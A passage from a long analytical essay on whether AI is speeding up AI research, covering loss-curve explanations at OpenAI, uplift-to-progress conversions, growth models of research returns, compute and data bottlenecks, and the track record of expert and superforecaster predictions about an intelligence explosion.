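A company that makes no progress for two years and then catches up within nine months moves at 3.7 times its normal pace during those months. Compared with the previous two years, the speed-up is infinite. A backlog can therefore produce a very large ratio without any change in how fast people do research.

Several of these causes may have operated together, but each predicts something different:

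| Possible cause of the faster fall in loss | What we should see if it is the main cause |
|---|---|
| Human research that arrived all at once | The fall slows down once OpenAI has used up the backlog |
| Recovery from failed training runs | New models return to the line that OpenAI was on before the failures |
| More training compute | The change disappears when loss is plotted against compute instead of time |
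| Choice of test text | Loss on other kinds of text shows a smaller change or none |
| AI that speeds up research | Efficiency keeps improving faster after the backlog is gone, and improves faster still as models get better |

The long flat period is evidence for the backlog and failed-run explanations, and so is GPT-4.5. This unusually large model from early 2025 had about the same loss as GPT-5.5, which came out after the change. Part of the fall in loss in 2026 therefore only brought OpenAI back to a level it had already reached with a bigger model. Returning to that level can't explain the further fall from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6.2.

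The role of compute is harder to judge. METR is confident that training compute did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic, but there is no equivalent finding for OpenAI. Models that learned from more code, or from code more like OpenAI's own, would also improve on this test text without predicting other text much better. Ivanov's finding that the type of text made little difference is mildly reassuring, but it concerns other companies' models.

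The case for AI as the original cause is weak. The loss curve turned in February, but until June, agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for less total time than people worked. The models behind that turn took months to develop, so the research for them happened even earlier. AI could have contributed much more to the models released in the autumn. To separate its contribution from the backlog, we would need to see whether the loss keeps falling at the same rate in 2027.

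### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

If AI did double the pace of progress at Anthropic, it must have made the researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. She estimates the size of this effect in three steps.

Cotra starts by separating algorithms from compute. Gains from the two multiply, so their growth rates add. If each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, doubling the total means going from two units to four. If compute still contributes one, algorithms have to contribute three, so algorithmic progress must have tripled. If algorithms used to contribute twice as much as compute, algorithmic progress only has to rise 2.5-fold. She uses a range of 2 to 3, because the overall speed-up may be less than twofold and AI may not have caused all of it.

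Next she converts algorithmic progress into labour. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, and Cotra assumes that labour and experimental compute are equally important:

pace of algorithmic progress = √(labour × experimental compute)

With the same compute, labour has to rise about fourfold to double the pace of progress and about ninefold to triple it.

Finally, Cotra allows for ideas getting harder to find. If algorithmic progress has run at three times its old pace for six months, researchers have used up eighteen months' worth of discoveries, while staff and compute have had only six months to grow. The uplift therefore has to increase to keep the pace constant. She raises her estimate to about 10 to account for this, and says the true figure could be substantially higher or lower.

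She uses "tenfold uplift" to mean the equivalent of giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes in the outside world. This differs from making the team ten times as large, because people in large teams get in each other's way.

We can also run the calculation forwards, from uplift to overall progress. In the table, we assume that algorithms and compute previously contributed equally, and we leave out the third step.

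| Uplift | Pace of algorithmic progress | Overall pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 3 | 2 |
| 12 | 3.5 | 2.2 |

If uplift was 2.5 in the spring, which is Kwa's central estimate, AI would therefore have made progress only about 1.3 times as fast, at the bottom of METR's plausible range. For AI to have doubled the pace by October, uplift must have risen several-fold since the spring, or one of Cotra's assumptions must be wrong.

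The assumption about experimental compute matters most. Tripling the pace takes an uplift of about 5 if labour accounts for two-thirds of algorithmic progress instead of half, and 27 if it accounts for one-third. The formula also assumes that researchers can make up for scarce compute by working faster. If the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 0.5, and both are equally important at the start, even unlimited labour could only double the pace of algorithmic progress. AI might get around this limit by making each experiment more informative, which would have the same effect as adding compute.

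Cotra finds it striking that her figure is close to the informal estimates of Anthropic's staff, who say internal models now give them an uplift of about 12. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because her range is wide and the staff may be overestimating, as developers did in METR's first trial. Correcting for an error of that size would reduce 12 to about 8, which is still within her range, but the error may be larger for people who can no longer easily imagine working without AI.

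Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that even the much lower estimate staff gave for Mythos Preview, a fourfold uplift, is very unlikely. It would mean that Anthropic was indifferent between keeping its AI tools and having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking, with no AI. By the same standard, a twelvefold uplift with newer models is a far stronger claim.

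Anthropic's own conversion in April also implied a much smaller speed-up from a given uplift than Cotra's did. The company judged that doubling overall progress would take an uplift of about 40, roughly ten times the 4 that its staff reported. The rough formula that Kwa took from Greenblatt gives a speed-up of 1.77 for an uplift of only 2.83. If Anthropic's conversion is right, an uplift of 12 is too small to double the pace, and something besides AI must have caused a good part of the acceleration. If Greenblatt's is closer to right, AI could have doubled the pace with an uplift well below 12, and the staff's estimates could be far too high without weakening METR's conclusion.

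## Would AI that improves AI keep speeding up?

Even if AI has doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, that pace could stay at its new level or fall back. For it to keep rising without extra staff or chips, each improvement in AI has to speed up research by more than enough to offset the added difficulty of finding the next one. Economists compare these two effects with a model they first applied to whole economies, where it helped explain why growth stayed roughly constant in the twentieth century while the number of researchers rose exponentially.

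### The growth model

The model uses elasticities. For example, if a team's output is proportional to the square root of its size, the elasticity is 0.5, because 1% more people produce about 0.5% more output. Doubling the team raises output by 41%.

The standard model of research has two inputs, research labour (L) and the level that technology has already reached. For AI, that level is algorithmic efficiency (A):

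rate of improvement in A = L^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here λ (lambda) is the elasticity of progress with respect to labour. It is usually below 1, because people working on the same subject at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5 and the team stays the same size, the yearly percentage gain in efficiency halves each time efficiency quadruples.

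Companies can offset this by hiring more people. But suppose AI takes over all the research and runs on a fixed stock of chips. When a better algorithm halves the compute that an AI researcher needs, the same chips can run twice as many of them. L then grows in proportion to A, and the formula becomes:

rate of improvement in A = A^(1 + λ − β)

The percentage growth rate is therefore A^(λ − β). It rises with A if λ is greater than β, stays constant if they are equal, and falls if λ is smaller. The table shows how long it would take efficiency to double ten times, a roughly thousandfold gain.

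| λ − β | Each doubling, compared with the last | Ten doublings, compared with the first | Total if the first takes nine months |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.2 | 13% less time | 5.8 times as long | 4.3 years |
| 0 | The same time | 10 times as long | 7.5 years |
| −0.2 | 15% more time | 20 times as long | 15 years |

In the top row, the formula reaches infinity in just under six years. In the bottom row, growth never stops but keeps getting slower. Small errors in λ or β therefore greatly change the forecast.

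Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates the model with AI systems that write research papers. At first, one system writes a paper a month. Two papers double efficiency, so a second system can run on the same chips. If every doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows down. If every doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and efficiency becomes infinite after eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up as long as each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the last.

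Researchers usually combine the two elasticities into one number, the returns to research, r = λ/β. r is how many times efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1. In Forethought's examples, r is about 0.6 in the fizzle and 1.7 in the explosion.

### Falling research productivity

There is good evidence that ideas get harder to find. The best-known study is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020). *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* by Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) summarises it as showing that fields such as computer hardware, agriculture and drug development needed much more research labour to sustain the same rate of progress. The research effort behind Moore's law rose eighteenfold, so progress per unit of effort fell by about 94%.

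Between 1971 and 2014, transistor counts doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled only about four times, which makes r roughly 5. Forethought cites similar estimates, about 7 for computer hardware and 5 for the chips used in AI. Chip progress never exploded, because better chips did not replace the people who designed them. Falling research productivity, which sceptics often treat as evidence that AI progress can't feed on itself, shows that β is greater than zero, but an explosion is impossible in this model only if β is at least as large as λ.

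### Estimates for AI software

When progress is steady, r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) estimates r for five kinds of software using more elaborate statistical methods. The ranges in the table cover 90% of the probability, except for chess, where Tadepalli calculated a 95% range from the published standard error.

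| Kind of software | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chess programs | 0.8 | 0.5–1.1 |
| Linear programming (finding the best use of limited resources) | 1.1 | 0.3–3.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| SAT solvers (checking whether logical conditions can all hold) | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |

Four of the five central estimates are above 1, but only the range for SAT solvers excludes values below 1. Chan and colleagues cite similar results from later work on three areas of AI research, with central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed in that range after AI had automated all the research, and nothing else slowed progress, it would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

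The data behind these estimates are poor. A study of chess programs could count only the people who write the leading programs, or everyone who works on game-playing software. The narrower group usually grows faster because it starts smaller, and faster growth in effort lowers the estimate of r. Researchers also borrow ideas from neighbouring fields, and their computers improve. Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the falling price of artificial light, but gave up because they couldn't decide which research on generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs to count. Erdil and colleagues often found that no measure of research effort explained progress significantly better than a model in which effort had no effect.

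Forethought adjusts the historical estimates upwards and then downwards. Most of them cover only the efficiency of training, so they leave out improvements that developers make after training, and including these might double r. They also leave out new abilities, which might double it again. Forethought's best guess after these adjustments is about 1 to 4. But researchers' computing power grew every year in the period the data cover, and it wouldn't grow if the stock of chips were fixed. Forethought therefore lowers the range to about 0.5 to 2. Each adjustment is a judgement, and is large enough that it could by itself change whether progress is predicted to keep speeding up.

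Tadepalli objects to the standard model's assumption that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. The model implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli replaces the single condition for an explosion with two: AI has to do more research with the same compute on the tasks it can already do, and the share of research tasks it can do has to grow. Efficiency gains alone would leave progress limited by the tasks humans still have to do, and if AI only took on more tasks, companies would have to spread the same chips over more work.

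Each condition has its own returns, and both have to exceed 1. The returns for efficiency are about 1.07 (95% range 0.45 to 2.52), because the compute needed for a given task has fallen about 2.5-fold a year while research staff has grown about 2.4-fold a year. The returns for the share of tasks are higher, at 3.45 (range 0.60 to 8.22).

Both exceeded 1 in the 49% of simulations that produced an explosion, but Tadepalli warns against reading this share as a probability. Explosions occurred in 85% of the fifth of simulations with the fastest efficiency progress and in none of the slowest fifth. The model leaves out shortages of compute for experiments and training, which would make explosions rarer.

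### How much research does one ECI point add?

Cunningham and colleagues approached the question through the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. They multiply three quantities, and acceleration sustains itself if the product is greater than 1:

returns to research × research gain per ECI point × ECI gain per unit of efficiency growth

The last quantity is about 6.5, because the ECI rises by about 6.5 points when training compute rises 2.7-fold, and the calculation assumes that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute. One ECI point then corresponds to about 15% more efficiency. The returns to research are about 1, because efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. With returns of 1, each 15% rise in efficiency makes further progress harder, and keeping up the pace takes 15% more research effort. Progress therefore accelerates by itself only if an extra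 ECI point raises research productivity by more than 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to raise Anthropic's research productivity by more than 15%.

The estimated uplift has so far grown by about 9% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released with its programming agent in February 2025, when the evidence for any uplift was weak. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold uplift, which is about what 9% per point compounds to over 16 points.

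The true average is probably lower. Kwa's central estimate is an uplift of 2.5, which would make the gain only 6% per point. The staff were also describing Mythos Preview, which is more capable than Opus 4.8, so the same uplift should be spread over more than 16 points. Research needs compute as well as labour, so a fourfold gain in labour produces less than a fourfold gain in research.

However, the average doesn't show whether the gain per point has increased recently. If all the uplift had come from the last eight points and none from the first eight, the recent gain would be 19% per point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising. As evidence that AI has become more valuable in research, they cite OpenAI's report in July that the share of its research compute running coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

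The threshold is as uncertain as the gain. If the returns to research were 1.9 instead of 1, the threshold would fall to 8% per point, and a 9% gain would be enough. If the returns were 0.5, the bottom of Forethought's range for fixed hardware, the threshold would rise to 31%. So the calculation is moderate evidence that acceleration was not yet self-sustaining by mid-2026, but it can't show how close AI was to the threshold.

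### What METR's findings at Anthropic changed

METR published its finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled after this calculation. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's analysis, then reconsidered each stage of the feedback loop. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides it into three stages:

| Stage | Davidson's new view of its strength |
|---|---|
| More capable AI provides more research labour | Much stronger than he thought |
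| More labour increases total research effort | Slightly stronger |
| More research effort makes AI more capable | A bit stronger |

The change at the first stage is the largest because research labour seems to have grown a lot while the ECI rose by only about two years' worth of progress. The second stage changed less. Progress sped up although training compute grew no faster than before, which counts against the view that extra labour is almost useless without extra compute. But it doesn't test the more moderate view, which Davidson finds more plausible, that compute will limit progress to several times today's pace.

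The third stage depends on how much of the speed-up came from AI. If AI contributed little, the same research effort must have produced more progress than expected. Davidson argues that anyone who accepts that progress has sped up must raise their estimate for at least one stage, unless other inputs, such as hiring or compute for experiments, also grew faster. This exception matters because METR's published findings don't rule out faster growth in either.

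Davidson concludes that an intelligence explosion has become more likely but "could still go either way". METR saw no sign of serious bottlenecks over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident.

### Can researchers make up for scarce compute?

Most of the remaining disagreement is about experiments. An AI company can run millions of copies of a good AI researcher, but they may all have to wait for the same chips to test their ideas.

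Economists use the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute to describe the problem. If it is above 1, the two are substitutes, and enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other. If it is below 1, they are complements, like bicycle frames and wheels. The table shows how research output changes when labour grows and compute for experiments stays fixed, assuming both are equally important at the start.

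| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 10 times the labour | With 100 times the labour | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | Unlimited |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | Unlimited |

The elasticity also changes the condition for an explosion. If labour and compute are substitutes, r has to exceed 1, as in the basic model. If the elasticity is exactly 1, the condition also depends on labour's share of research output: r has to exceed 2 if the share is a half, and 3 if it is a third. If labour and compute are complements, fixed compute eventually stops the acceleration unless ideas get easier to find as efficiency rises, and hardly anyone expects them to.

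Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this elasticity at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They looked at how the ratio of compute to staff changed as chips became cheaper relative to wages, and got 2.58, which makes labour and compute good substitutes. When they replaced the raw amount of compute with the number of experiments on models near the size of the leading ones, they got −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would make labour and experiments perfect complements.

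An invented example shows how the same history can support both answers. Suppose the price of compute halves while wages stay the same, and a company gives each researcher six times as much compute. The ratio of compute to researchers has risen sixfold after a twofold change in their relative price, which implies an elasticity of 2.58. But suppose the leading models also need six times as much compute as before. Each researcher can then run only as many full-scale experiments as before, and each experiment has tripled in price. The company has not cut back on experiments despite the higher price, which implies that it can't replace them with people and that the elasticity is zero.

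Neither figure deserves much weight. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and no direct data on compute for experiments. Based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024, they assumed that experiments always used a third as much compute as training. This assumption keeps the number of full-scale experiments constant, so it largely builds in the result that companies don't replace them with labour. The assumption may also be far from true, since Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

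Forethought argues that useful experiments often don't have to be nearly as large as the leading models. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. AI researchers could also catch mistakes before an experiment starts, stop it as soon as the answer is clear, and choose work that needs little compute, such as improving the tools around a finished model.

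Forethought also replies that with better algorithms, each experiment needs less compute, so the same chips can run more of them. This is true for experiments on models of a fixed ability, but not if experiments have to keep up with the best models, because a company will also use the better algorithms to improve those models. In that case, as Whitfill and Wu point out, the number of experiments it can run near the frontier stays the same.

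### Algorithms that pay off only at larger scale

Fixed compute could also slow progress by limiting the size of models. Some algorithms bring small gains in small training runs and much larger gains in large ones. The most important example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* reports experiments by Hans Gundlach and colleagues in which the transformer used compute about 6 times as efficiently as an LSTM with 10^15 operations of training, and 28 times as efficiently with 10^17. At the scale developers used when they introduced the transformer in 2017, it was probably about 91 times as efficient.

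Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency rose about 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 for developers who kept scaling up compute, but only 155-fold for a developer who stayed at 10^18 operations. Efficiency therefore doubled about every 7 months with growing compute and every 13 months at fixed compute. Almost all of the 155-fold gain came from one discovery, the transformer.

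This is a serious problem for estimates of r, because most of them use data from a period of rapidly growing compute. If the same research effort improves efficiency only about half as fast at a fixed scale, an r of 1.9 falls to just below 1. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only up to the point where training compute can make use of them. Capability would then stop rising even if AI researchers designed much better algorithms, because nobody would have enough chips to train the models that needed them.

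Cunningham and colleagues also give the best reply. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because they expected runs to keep growing. If compute stopped growing, they would have a reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as university researchers with few chips already do. So progress at a fixed scale may have been slow partly because researchers focused on algorithms for larger runs.

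Forethought's notes add that dependence on scale could even make an explosion more likely. Each large increase in compute may make a new set of algorithms worth finding. If AI took over research soon after such an increase, it would have many untried ideas to work through before it needed more chips, though nobody knows how many. The experiments behind this argument also measured only pretraining loss. Reinforcement learning, which has probably contributed more to recent progress, may depend on scale more or less than pretraining does.

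### Data and training time

AI also needs data to learn from. According to an estimate that Chan and colleagues cite, the supply of internet text will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. People may also be unable to provide useful examples for systems that are better than they are. Beren Millidge, whom Cunningham and colleagues cite, argues that most progress in algorithms has really been progress in data. Some of that progress, such as filtering bad text out of the training material, probably can't be repeated.

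The usual reply to concerns about a data shortage is that reinforcement learning lets models produce their own training data, and that AI systems could design the problems too. This reply is strongest for the parts of AI research where agents can check results quickly, and much weaker for biology, where a model may have to wait for a laboratory experiment. A data shortage is therefore more likely to limit an intelligence explosion to some fields than to prevent one.

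Training also takes time, currently three months or more for the largest models. If each new generation of AI had to be trained for that long after the previous one was finished, there could be at most four a year, however clever the researchers were.

Forethought replies that companies could use some of each efficiency gain to shorten training. For example, a 30-fold gain could cut the next run to a third of its length and still leave a tenfold gain for a better model. Companies can also keep improving a finished model without starting again. If each run could be shorter than the last, training time would delay an explosion but not prevent it. The arithmetic is right, but Forethought leaves open whether runs could keep getting shorter without using up too much of the gain, and Chan and colleagues know of no direct evidence on this.

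### Tasks that still need people

Even with enough chips and data, AI may be unable to do some of the research, and Amdahl's law would then limit the total speed-up. People who expect an intelligence explosion reply that the human share of the work will keep shrinking.

Tadepalli estimates how fast the share of work that still needs people shrinks by combining METR's time horizons with data on how long tasks take. By this estimate, each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that people still do. If people started with 50% of the work, three successive doublings would reduce their share to 20%, 8% and then about 3%. The maximum speed-up would rise from 2 times to 5, then to about 12 and 31. Tadepalli attributes only 46% of the growth in time horizons to software, so with fixed compute, those three doublings would take more than two years if software kept improving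 at its recent pace.

This argument works well against treating today's human tasks as a permanent limit, but its weakness is that it assumes a task's length determines whether AI can do it. Deciding which problem deserves a year's work may take a good researcher only an afternoon. In METR's November tests, models still couldn't design evaluations that METR's researchers found useful, even though the models' time horizons had become much longer. If a tenth of research consists of judgement that AI doesn't gain as its time horizons lengthen, the maximum speed-up is still tenfold.

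Anthropic has better data but hasn't made them fully public. It has divided its model research and development into 378 kinds of task and rated how far AI has automated each one, but it has published only the totals. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the remaining human work consists of long tasks, which AI should soon be able to do, or of tasks that require judgement.

### A burst or a long explosion

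If AI research speeds up a lot when AI first takes it over, there can be a burst of extremely fast progress even when the returns to research are too low for progress to keep accelerating. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden model the size of an explosion with four main quantities: the initial speed-up, the returns to research, the distance to the limits of software, and the diminishing returns to having many researchers work in parallel.

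Forethought gives an example in which full automation shortens the doubling time of AI software to one month. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, so the first five take 30, 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. AI still improves about 30-fold in ten months, which would take almost four years at a doubling time of nine months. But the next five doublings would take about three and a half years, so by then progress would be about as fast as before automation. If r is 3 instead, the first five doublings take about 30, 19, 12, 8 and 5 days, and the formula reaches infinity in less than three months.

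People trying to prepare would find it hard to distinguish the first ten months of the burst from an explosion, although doubling times lengthen from the start in a burst and shrink in an explosion. Faster progress when companies first hand research over to AI is therefore weak evidence about how far the process will go.

Even a real explosion would end, because there must be some limit to what software can achieve on a given set of chips, and r has to fall to zero as AI approaches it. Forethought sees no reason to expect this limit to be just above human ability. People differ a great deal in ability, and companies will probably train the first fully automated researchers with far more computation than a human brain performs before adulthood, which suggests that learning could become much more efficient. This is a reasonable argument that the limit is far away, but it doesn't show that r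 would stay above 1 for most of the distance, because the easy improvements could run out long before AI reaches the limit.

In practice, the stock of chips wouldn't stay fixed either. Better AI brings in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips and data, which in turn produce better AI. Cunningham and colleagues note that this loop already operates at AI companies and could accelerate progress even if the software loop were too weak to do so alone. It is slower than the software loop because it depends on factories, power stations and permission to build. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition stopped at least 20 data center projects in the United States.

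## How much weight does expert judgement deserve?

The growth models depend on quantities that nobody has measured well, so many people ask experts instead. Researchers may have noticed things that no model includes, such as how often a promising idea fails at full scale. But experts' answers depend on how the question is worded and on what they stand to gain, and nobody has practice at predicting an intelligence explosion.

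### What AI researchers answered

The best-known survey dates from October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports answers from 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Only 15% of those contacted replied, which would distort the results if believers in rapid progress replied more often than sceptics. In the journal version, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues found that most groups responded at similar rates, but within each group, the people who replied may still have held different opinions from those who didn't.

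About 300 respondents judged an argument close to Good's. It holds that once AI does nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. The median respondent gave a 41–60% chance that this is broadly correct. Groups of similar size estimated what would happen after machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people:

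| Outcome | Median within 2 years | Median within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Explosive technological progress | 20% | 80% |
| AI vastly better than humans | 10% | 60% |

Surveys in 2016 and 2022 produced almost the same answers. Yet between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT came out, the date by which researchers gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task moved 13 years closer. Researchers seem to have treated better models as a sign that human-level AI was coming sooner, but not as evidence about what would follow. That is a sensible reading of the evidence, but many may instead have had no firm view and chosen an answer near the middle.

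The dates experts give are unreliable. One group of researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. Another group gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people by 2116. Since occupations consist of tasks, the two dates should be close together, but they are about 70 years apart. Earlier surveys also found a gap of more than 60 years.

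Grace and colleagues don't know why people gave different answers about tasks and occupations. Only people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People asked about occupations had first considered specific jobs, including surgeon and AI researcher, and may have thought more about physical work. Some may have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, although the question was about what would be feasible.

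The 2047 estimate combines answers to two versions of the same question. The result was 17 years away when people named the year by which they would give a 50% chance, but 34 years away when they gave probabilities for fixed dates.

Another answer fits poorly with the near-even odds on an explosion. Respondents estimated how much slower AI progress would have been over the past decade with only half as much of various inputs. They thought halving researcher effort would have slowed progress less than halving the fall in computing costs. If they are right, adding many AI systems as researchers might speed up progress less than the feedback argument requires. But so many respondents answered 0% or 100% that Grace and colleagues suspect some misunderstood the question.

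### Panels since 2025

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, a panel with 339 experts whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveys repeatedly. In most of their forecasts, the experts expect much less progress than company leaders who warn that superintelligence is imminent. About half of the variation in the forecasts comes from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

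The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the panel's spring 2026 forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms very good professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. The median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, assuming that AGI arrives before 2100, which both groups gave an 80% chance. Without that assumption, the experts' forecasts would give AGI a 50% chance of arriving by around 2057.

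An earlier LEAP result shows how easily a wording problem can change what a number means. The first version of the white paper reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. But titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that the experts had estimated what percentage of the panel would, in 2030, choose "rapid" as the best description of AI progress.

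The share of the panel that an expert expects to choose "rapid" can be very different from the probability the expert gives to rapid progress. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it doesn't. The expert should then answer 36%. At least one superforecaster admitted to misreading the question, so nobody can be sure what the reported 23% measures. The institute corrected its text but defended the format, because it can later score forecasts about the panel's votes, whereas people may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid. That is an advantage, but titotal is right that the institute should also have asked a direct question.

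### The pilot on a threefold acceleration

METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked about something much closer to an intelligence explosion in their pilot study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025). Eight experts and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would triple in speed.

The measure was "effective compute", which counts both bigger training runs and better methods. The answer is yes only if effective compute grows by as large a factor in some two-year period, 2027–2028 at the latest, as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

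| Assumption | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI does better than human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |

The two groups nearly agree once they assume that AI can do month-long research. This assumption has the same effect as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2.5 for the superforecasters, but only 1.03 for the experts. The experts may have expected AI to reach that level anyway, or doubted that it would remove the other bottlenecks. With eight people, the median can also stay the same even if several of them change their minds.

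METR saw signs in the written explanations that participants had understood the question differently. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to imply AGI, while the superforecasters were split. This probably contributed to a much larger disagreement about consequences. For each of four extreme events, such as world energy consumption doubling within a year, the experts' median forecast was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap remained when both groups were asked to assume the acceleration would happen.

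"Expert" was also a loose category. Five of the eight experts had a relevant higher degree or had done machine-learning research, and the others qualified because they had experience forecasting AI. METR calls the results only suggestive, which seems right for a sample of 18 people.

### Too cautious, then too bold

Several recent forecasts were wrong, mostly because AI improved faster than people expected. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts, including Todd's own, with what happened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives another example from a benchmark of hard programming problems.

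| Forecast | Predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers in 2023: AI solves a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Problem | Even odds by 2050 | September 2026 |
| LEAP experts in late 2025: best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) in 2026 | 14% | 33% soon after the survey closed |
| LEAP experts in spring 2026: longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May 8 |
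| Todd in 2025: best score on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Ryan Greenblatt: speed-up of AI progress in 2026 | 1.15 to 1.3 times | About 2 times at Anthropic, by METR's estimate |

Some of these misses are smaller than they look. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the programming score came from only 15 problems, so 33% meant five correct answers. METR considered a speed-up of 1.3 at Anthropic plausible as well, so Greenblatt's estimate may have been only slightly too low.

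Even so, forecasters have clearly tended to underestimate AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on 38 questions settled by mid-2025. Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology, so general caution about technology doesn't explain the pattern. Todd thinks he underestimated AI progress partly because he didn't know whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, and he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated a rise from 10% to 20% on a benchmark as much bigger than one from 2% to 4%, although both can represent the same amount of progress.

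Company leaders have tended to err in the other direction. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks prominent public predictions, and only one of the five settled so far came true. The failures include Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Dario Amodei's prediction that it would be writing 90% of code by then. Todd judges the leaders less harshly, estimating that what they promised in six months usually took six to eighteen. The two assessments are compatible, because the ledger counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a failure. The site also selects prominent predictions, which are likely to be among the boldest.

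The scenario *AI 2027* also predicted faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later revised that figure to about 75%.

This record is a weak reason to raise every expert probability of an explosion. Most of the misses in the table happened because the faster trend since 2024 continued, so they are closer to one mistake than to five. They also concern what models can do, whereas most forecasters were right that AI would have had little effect on economic output and employment by now. Errors can also change direction. In 2025 Greenblatt gave too much credit to arguments for very fast progress, and a year later he expected too little progress.

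### Practice without feedback

People become good at prediction by doing it often and finding out quickly whether they were right. A weather forecaster who says "70% chance of rain" learns the answer the next day, and after a few hundred such days can see whether it rained on about 70% of them. AI researchers get this kind of feedback on their experiments but not on their predictions about the future of their field. Grace and colleagues cite Philip Tetlock's research showing that experts often forecast badly even within their own subject.

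There will be at most one first intelligence explosion, and a single event is weak evidence of who forecast it better. Suppose one person gives an event a 20% chance and another gives it 8%. If it doesn't happen, the first had given that outcome 80% and the second 92%, so the result favours the second by only 1.15 to 1. If events of this kind happen 20% of the time, it would take about forty independent questions for the record to favour the first person by 20 to 1.

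A superforecaster's record is the best substitute, but it comes from ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) describes the same problem for AI forecasters, which now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. Researchers don't yet know how much of that skill carries over to less common questions, such as what would happen if some other event happened first. The pilot's most interesting questions were of this kind.

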